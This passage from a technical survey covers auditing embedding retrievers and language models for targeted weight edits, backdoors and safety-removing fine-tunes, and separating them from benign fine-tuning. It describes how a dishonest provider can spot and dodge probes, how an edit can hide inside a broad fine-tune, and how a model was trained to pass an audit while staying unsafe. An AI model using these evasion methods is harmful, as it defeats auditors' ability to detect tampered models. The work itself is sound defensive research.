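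Sensitive probes have another weakness when someone else runs the model. A dishonest provider can keep a copy of the original and use it to answer any query that looks like a test. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, proved that sensitivity itself makes probes easier to recognize. Let Δ be the difference between the probability that a modification changes the answer to a probe and the probability that it changes the answer to a genuine query, averaged over many modifications. The best possible detector of probes then has a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on probes and on genuine queries, of at least

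$$\frac{1+|\Delta|}{2}.$$

For five published ways of making probes for image classifiers, this minimum ranged from 52.9% to 71.1%. Detectors that also used other clues did far better. Hoque and colleagues found that if the provider knew which method the auditor used and filtered out suspected probes, all five methods became less efficient than using ordinary images.

Real medical or payment queries from a log are much harder for a provider to recognize as tests, as long as the auditor doesn't send thousands at once. An auditor who has downloaded the retriever can use any probe, because the probes don't pass through a provider.

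## Whether an edit can be told apart from benign fine-tuning

An auditor who finds a query whose embedding moved a long way still has to decide whether benign fine-tuning could have moved it. A test of equality can't answer this, because it also flags models that have only had benign fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues' test, for example, detected ordinary fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

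Adding probes makes the test more sensitive to any change, but doesn't help it distinguish an edit from benign fine-tuning. Suppose benign fine-tuning changes a retriever's pooled vectors enough to give an MMD² of 0.001. With a 5% threshold of about 0.20/*n*, as in the pooled test above, the test has an even chance of flagging the fine-tuned model with about 200 probes. It needs about 250,000 probes to have the same chance of flagging an edit that affects one text in 1,000.

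The auditor needs a null hypothesis that is true of benign fine-tuning and false of a targeted edit. The hypothesis could be that the model changed by no more than a set amount, that it behaves like benign fine-tuned variants of the same original, or that its changes are spread over the probes the way benign training spreads them.

### A tolerance on the size of the change

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let the auditor choose how much change to accept. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two models' distributions of scores lie within a tolerance κ of each other:

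$$D(P_f,P_g)\le\kappa.$$

Like MMD, the distance *D* is the largest gap between two averages of φ, where φ can be any function in a chosen set. For *D*, these functions are small neural networks whose outputs stay between −*q* and *q*, for some *q* below 1/2.

The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each prompt *x*, multiplies it by

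$$S(x)=\frac{1+\varphi(b_f(x))-\varphi(b_g(x))}{e^{\kappa}},$$

where *b_f* and *b_g* are the scores of the two models' answers. Between bets, the network trains on the earlier answers to find a function that separates the models better. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator averages at most 1 + κ, which never exceeds *e*^κ, so the auditor can't expect to gain.

The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that it ever does is at most α. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop at any time, which isn't valid with an ordinary test. If the wealth grew by 1% per prompt, the alarm would come after about 300 prompts. If the change exceeds the tolerance and the network learns well enough, the test will eventually raise an alarm.

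Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned three language models to remove their safety training and kept ten versions of each. Even for the versions of Llama 3 8B closest to the original, the test raised an alarm almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each model with itself, using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

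They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and describing code. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. The test flagged all five models in every trial. Higher tolerances let more of them pass, but one of the five was further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less, so no single tolerance could have accepted all five and rejected that version.

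Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors. Under the definition of *D*, changing one answer changes φ by less than 1, so an edit that affects a share ε of prompts changes the average of φ by less than ε. An edit that affects fewer than 0.38% of prompts therefore always satisfies the null hypothesis at a tolerance of 0.0038, so the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however many prompts the auditor uses.

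A limit on a retriever's average displacement has the same weakness. If benign fine-tuning moves texts by 0.20 on average, and an edit moves one text in 1,000 by 0.80 instead, the average rises only to 0.2006. The auditor could limit the largest displacement, which an edit can exceed even if it affects few texts. But to choose that limit, the auditor must know how far benign fine-tuning moves the most affected of 10,000 texts, and the only way to find out is to measure models known to have had only benign fine-tuning.

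### A reference population of honest variants

Suppose the auditor has *m* honest variants of the same original and computes the same statistic *T* for each of them and for the suspect model. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,T_i\ge T_{\text{suspect}}\}}{m+1}.$$

If the suspect model is benign and comes from the same population as the *m* reference variants, it is equally likely to take any rank among the *m* + 1 models. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its p-value can't fall below 1/(*m* + 1). An auditor therefore needs at least 19 variants to reach a p-value of 0.05. With the 355 fine-tuned versions of BGE-M3 that Dai and colleagues counted, the minimum is 1/356, or about 0.003. An auditor who applied that threshold to 6,000 benign models would still flag about 17 of them.

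The 355 versions are unlikely to form one population. Some popular ones listed by Dai and colleagues are an adaptation to Korean with over 85,000 downloads, two to Spanish law and one to English law. The Korean version probably moves Korean text much more than English text, so its largest displacement is a poor guide to what to expect from a legal retriever. If only the three legal versions are comparable with the suspect, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

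Some variants may also descend from one another, and some may be edited themselves. If five edited models in the population scored higher than the suspect, the p-value would be at least 6/356, or about 0.017.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how a small set of clean models can mislead. The paper sets a threshold from clean language models and applies it to the weights of other models. In one run, the method flagged two of six clean models, apparently because their updates were unusually large. After rescaling every update to the typical clean size, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 models with backdoors. But with only six clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. For another family of models, the threshold came from a single clean model.

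The choice of statistic matters as much as the population. *CANARY* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model's internal activations with those of its base and flags the model if the average squared shift far exceeds what benign fine-tuning would cause. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested this method on models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across four settings, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.73 for CANARY and 0.64 to 0.74 for the size of the weight update, so harmful fine-tuning evidently doesn't have to change a model more than benign fine-tuning does.

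Bao and colleagues did much better with a second reference population, made up of models known to be harmful. Their method expresses the suspect's weight update as a mixture of the average harmful update and the average harmless one. The score is the harmful share,

$$s=\frac{\gamma_{\text{harmful}}}{\gamma_{\text{harmful}}+\gamma_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where the two γ are the best-fitting nonnegative weights. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00, and four to eight reference models for each training objective were nearly as good as sixteen. In one setting, each pair of models saw exactly the same prompts and differed only in whether the example answers complied or refused. The AUROC there was 0.99, so the method was responding to what the training taught and not just to its subject.

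This approach may not carry over to targeted edits. Compliance with harmful requests is one broad behavior, and many training runs that produce it shift the weights in a similar direction. An edit that redirects a question about refunds may have little in common with one that redirects a question about drug doses.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, studied a more surgical edit, which removes a language model's tendency to refuse. The audit adds two measures. One is how much of the original model's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts survives, and the other is the share of the weight update that lies in its strongest direction. On 57 edited models and 37 benign variants, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the first measure alone and 0.90 for the second. With a threshold chosen on other model families, the audit detected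 90% of the edited models and flagged 11% of the benign ones.

The second measure alone also responds to benign low-rank edits. The first measure corrects for this because the auditor knows which behavior to check. Someone who audits a retriever for an edit with an unknown target has no such measure. The audit also depends on using the right reference model. When Hurtado used an already stripped model as the supposed original, both of the stripped models he tried passed the audit.

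An auditor who knows the suspect model's training data can create a better comparison population by repeating the training. With nineteen runs on the declared data, each using a different random seed, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.05, and the comparison would be against similarly trained models. This would be expensive for a retriever like ChEmbed, which was trained on 1.7 million pairs, and it relies on the publisher to release the data and describe the training recipe accurately.

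### The shape of the change

Size alone ignores how the movement is distributed. Broad training usually moves most texts somewhat, while a targeted edit moves a few texts a long way. Two statistics capture this difference. The first is the ratio of the largest displacement to the median, and the second is the share of all displacement that belongs to the top 0.1% of probes:

$$R=\frac{\max_i\delta(x_i)}{\operatorname{median}_i\,\delta(x_i)},\qquad S=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top }0.1\%}\delta(x_i)}{\sum_i\delta(x_i)}.$$

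If every probe moves equally far, *R* is 1 and *S* is 0.1%. Doubling every displacement changes neither *R* nor *S*, so a model doesn't look suspicious just because its publisher trained it harder. If the publisher may have rotated the vectors, the auditor should use the residuals after Procrustes alignment instead of δ.

The table below uses invented numbers for four models and 10,000 probes, so the top 0.1% is ten probes. The CKA column assumes 1 − CKA is approximately the average squared displacement.

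| Invented model | Displacements | *R* | *S* | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad honest fine-tune | Bell curve with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.18% | 0.96 |
| Targeted edit | 10 probes move 0.80, the rest 0.01 | 80 | 7.4% | 0.999 |
| Narrow honest fine-tune | 500 chemistry probes move 0.50, the rest 0.02 | 25 | 1.1% | 0.99 |
| Edit inside the broad fine-tune | 10 probes move 0.80, the rest as in the first row | 4.0 | 0.40% | 0.96 |

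CKA, which here reflects the size of the change, ranks the targeted edit as the model closest to the original. Both shape statistics score it far above the broad fine-tune, so for this pair only they correctly identify which model was surgically edited.

*R* depends on a single probe, so one odd text, such as an empty string or a rare symbol, can make an honest model look edited. *S* is steadier, but it needs several affected probes to reveal an edit. If the edit in the last row moved one probe instead of ten, *R* would stay at 4.0, but *S* would drop to about 0.21%, close to the honest value of 0.18%. Both statistics also depend on the number and choice of probes, so the auditor has to use the same set for every model.

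### Narrow fine-tuning and honest edits

The narrow, benign chemistry fine-tune in the table looks more suspicious by both measures than the edit hidden inside a broad fine-tune, so a threshold low enough to catch the hidden edit would also flag the chemistry model.

One remedy is to compare each probe with similar texts instead of with the whole sample. The auditor finds, say, the 50 probes nearest to *x* in the reference model and divides δ(*x*) by their median displacement. In the invented chemistry model, every chemistry query has moved as far as its neighbors, so this local ratio is about 1. In the hidden edit, the ratio stays near 4 as long as most of each affected query's neighbors are unaffected. The hidden edit then scores higher than the chemistry model, as it should.

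Local ratios can miss an edit that affects every phrasing of a question. If the probe set contains many of those phrasings, an affected probe's neighbors move too, and the ratio falls back toward 1. Chen and Zhu found that some edits spread to related prompts, which suggests that this could happen often. Local ratios can also raise false alarms, for instance when a benign fine-tune adds new vocabulary, as ChEmbed does.

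Honest publishers also edit retrievers directly. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *DREditor*, adapt a retriever to a new field by adding one matrix at the end, without any further training. If *X_q* and *X_a* hold the vectors of sample questions and their answers as columns, the correction is the Δ*W* that minimizes

$$\|(I+\Delta W)X_q-X_a\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|\Delta W X_a\|_F^2.$$

The first term pulls each question toward its answer, the second keeps the answers where they were, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. A single formula gives the solution, without many rounds of training. On a set of scientific claims, this method raised the score of the retriever SBERT from 55.5 to 70.2 in 7 seconds. Fine-tuning an added layer took about 3 minutes and reached 68.1.

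Although the method is called an edit, its effects are broad because the same matrix multiplies every vector the model produces. It shouldn't cause the isolated jumps that *R* and *S* measure, but it can appear to when questions are rare among the probes. Huang and colleagues' plots show the questions moving while the answers stay almost still. If an auditor used 100 questions and 9,900 passages, and the questions moved by 0.30 and the passages by 0.01, *R* would be 30. Computing *R* and *S* separately for questions and passages avoids this problem.

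The auditor could also remove any linear change by fitting the best linear map from the reference model's raw vectors to the suspect's, using many more probes than the vectors have dimensions. DREditor's change is exactly linear, so it would leave no residual for any text. But this step would also erase the face-recognition edits of Zehavi and colleagues, which are linear changes at the last layer. The auditor should therefore check the displacements with and without this correction.

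A benign edit is hardest to tell apart from an attack when it is narrow. An update to a hospital's dosage guideline that affects five queries could produce exactly the same displacements as an attack on those queries, so no statistic based on displacement can separate the two.

### An edit inside a real fine-tune

An editor who also fine-tunes the model makes the edit harder to detect, because fine-tuning increases the honest displacements to which the edited probes are compared. In the table, the edited probes lie 12 standard deviations above the honest average. If the fine-tuning were twice as strong, honest displacements would average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the same ten probes at 0.80 would be only 4 standard deviations above the average. *R* would be 2.0 and *S* would be 0.20%, almost exactly the values for honest training alone.

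Counting extreme probes would still help. If honest probes follow a bell curve, only about 0.3 of 10,000 would be expected above 0.80, so ten would be a clear excess. Higher criticism tests for this kind of excess, and the sparse-mixture boundary gives the limit of what it can detect. But the auditor has to know the tail of the honest distribution, which again requires a large, comparable reference population.

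Someone may also fine-tune a model that another person has edited. Liu and colleagues tested whether CareAttack survives this by training the edited retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, further with LoRA on harmless prompts and passages. They left out the 100 target prompts and selected the final version by its performance on harmless data. The table shows how many chosen passages per prompt the edit had added to the top five, and how much of that gain remained after the later training.

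| Dataset | Gain from the edit | Gain left after later training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.28 | 0.24 | 85.7% |
| MS MARCO | 2.97 | 2.42 | 81.5% |
| Natural Questions | 2.28 | 2.15 | 94.3% |

The HotpotQA percentage is weak evidence, because the edit had added only 0.28 passages per prompt and the later training removed 0.04. The other two rows are stronger evidence that a publisher could describe its training data truthfully and still distribute an edited model.

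The experiment was also a mild test of whether the edit's effect survives fine-tuning. The LoRA training changed only the query and value matrices, while CareAttack had edited a different type of matrix in the last three layers, so the training left the edited matrices unchanged. Full fine-tuning would change them too and might remove more of the effect, but Liu and colleagues did not try it.

These results affect the choice of reference model. If the auditor compares the later publisher's model with its immediate parent, both contain the edit, and the comparison shows only the later publisher's benign fine-tuning. A comparison with the official original shows the edit, but also the accumulated drift from every step in between. An auditor with the weights can separate the edit from later training in a case like this one, because a LoRA adapter changes only the matrices it covers, so any difference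 from the original in the other matrices must come from an earlier step.

An editor who knows the test may be able to train a model to pass it. Hurtado fine-tuned one small language model against his own audit until both of the audit's measures looked benign. The model still gave unsafe answers to all 20 held-out harmful prompts, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 0.59 to 0.58. In six ordinary fine-tuning runs on related models, the weight measure stayed high, so evasion seems to require deliberate effort. Nobody appears to have tried this against displacement-shape statistics, but there is no reason to think they would resist it.

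### Detecting edited facts in language models

Research on language models has come closer to detecting individual edits. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Has this Fact been Edited?* whether a classifier can tell an edited fact from one the model learned in its original training. They edited up to 1,000 facts at a time in two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and kept the edits that worked on a reworded prompt. They trained the classifier on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, giving it the model's last internal vector and 1,000 highest next-token probabilities for each fact.

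The table shows the results for GPT-J on two collections of facts. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100, and guessing scores about 50 here.

| Editing method | F1 on ZsRE | F1 on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |
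| None (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 |

ROME and MEMIT find the layers that seem to store a fact and rewrite them, which makes the model unusually confident in the new answer. MEND and MALMEN train a second network to produce the weight changes, and their edits leave a fainter trace. DisarmRAG uses the second approach, so its edits might be among the harder ones to recognize.

Classifiers trained on edits to the original models worked nearly as well on edits to instruction-tuned versions of them. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, F1 was 95 on the tuned version and 96.6 on the original. An auditor could therefore make practice edits to a trusted model and use the resulting classifier on a fine-tuned descendant. Transfer between collections of facts was less reliable. On MALMEN edits to CounterFact facts, a classifier trained on edits to ZsRE facts had an F1 of 25.9 for the tuned GPT-J and 6.8 for the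 tuned GPT-2 XL, both well below what guessing would score.

To use the classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, an auditor must already know the base model and the editing method, and must supply the fact to check. Youssef and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether a model has been edited at all and to detect edits made by fine-tuning.

The classifier's precision also depends on what share of the tested facts were edited. The control's scores suggest that the share was about half in the test data. At that ratio, the published precision and recall for ROME on ZsRE imply that the classifier flags about 1.4% of unedited facts. If only one fact in 1,000 were edited, about one in 15 flagged facts would be an actual edit. That would still narrow a search considerably, but each flagged fact would need a separate check.

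A retriever has no next-token probabilities. The nearest equivalents are probably the top-ranked passage's score and its lead over the second passage. An edit may raise both, just as ROME raises a language model's confidence. An auditor could train a classifier on these two numbers, but no published work seems to have tried it.

### The missing side-by-side experiment

No published experiment appears to apply MMD or CKA to edited and benignly fine-tuned copies of the same retriever. Dai and colleagues came closest by comparing an edited Contriever with the original and with Contriever-MS, but they compared only the singular values of the weights. The other evidence comes from language models or from unedited embedding models.

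*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tests detectors on a retriever with a backdoor, but these detectors score individual queries to find those that contain the trigger. One makes eight versions of a query by adding neutral words, such as "please" or "briefly", and measures how much the set of returned documents changes. Another measures how far the query's vector moves. Either unusual stability or unusual instability can indicate a trigger. An auditor could use the same check on a query that displacement had already made suspicious, but the check doesn't show how often queries would look equally unusual after benign fine-tuning.

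Such an experiment could test a prediction from the calculations above. A retriever with one edited query should be closer to the original than nearly any benign fine-tune when measured by CKA and MMD averaged over ordinary probes. It should be further away when measured by the largest local ratios, provided that the probes include an affected text. Contriever and Contriever-MS are public, and Dai and colleagues have released their code, so a first version would need little more than a few thousand probes and some additional benign variants.
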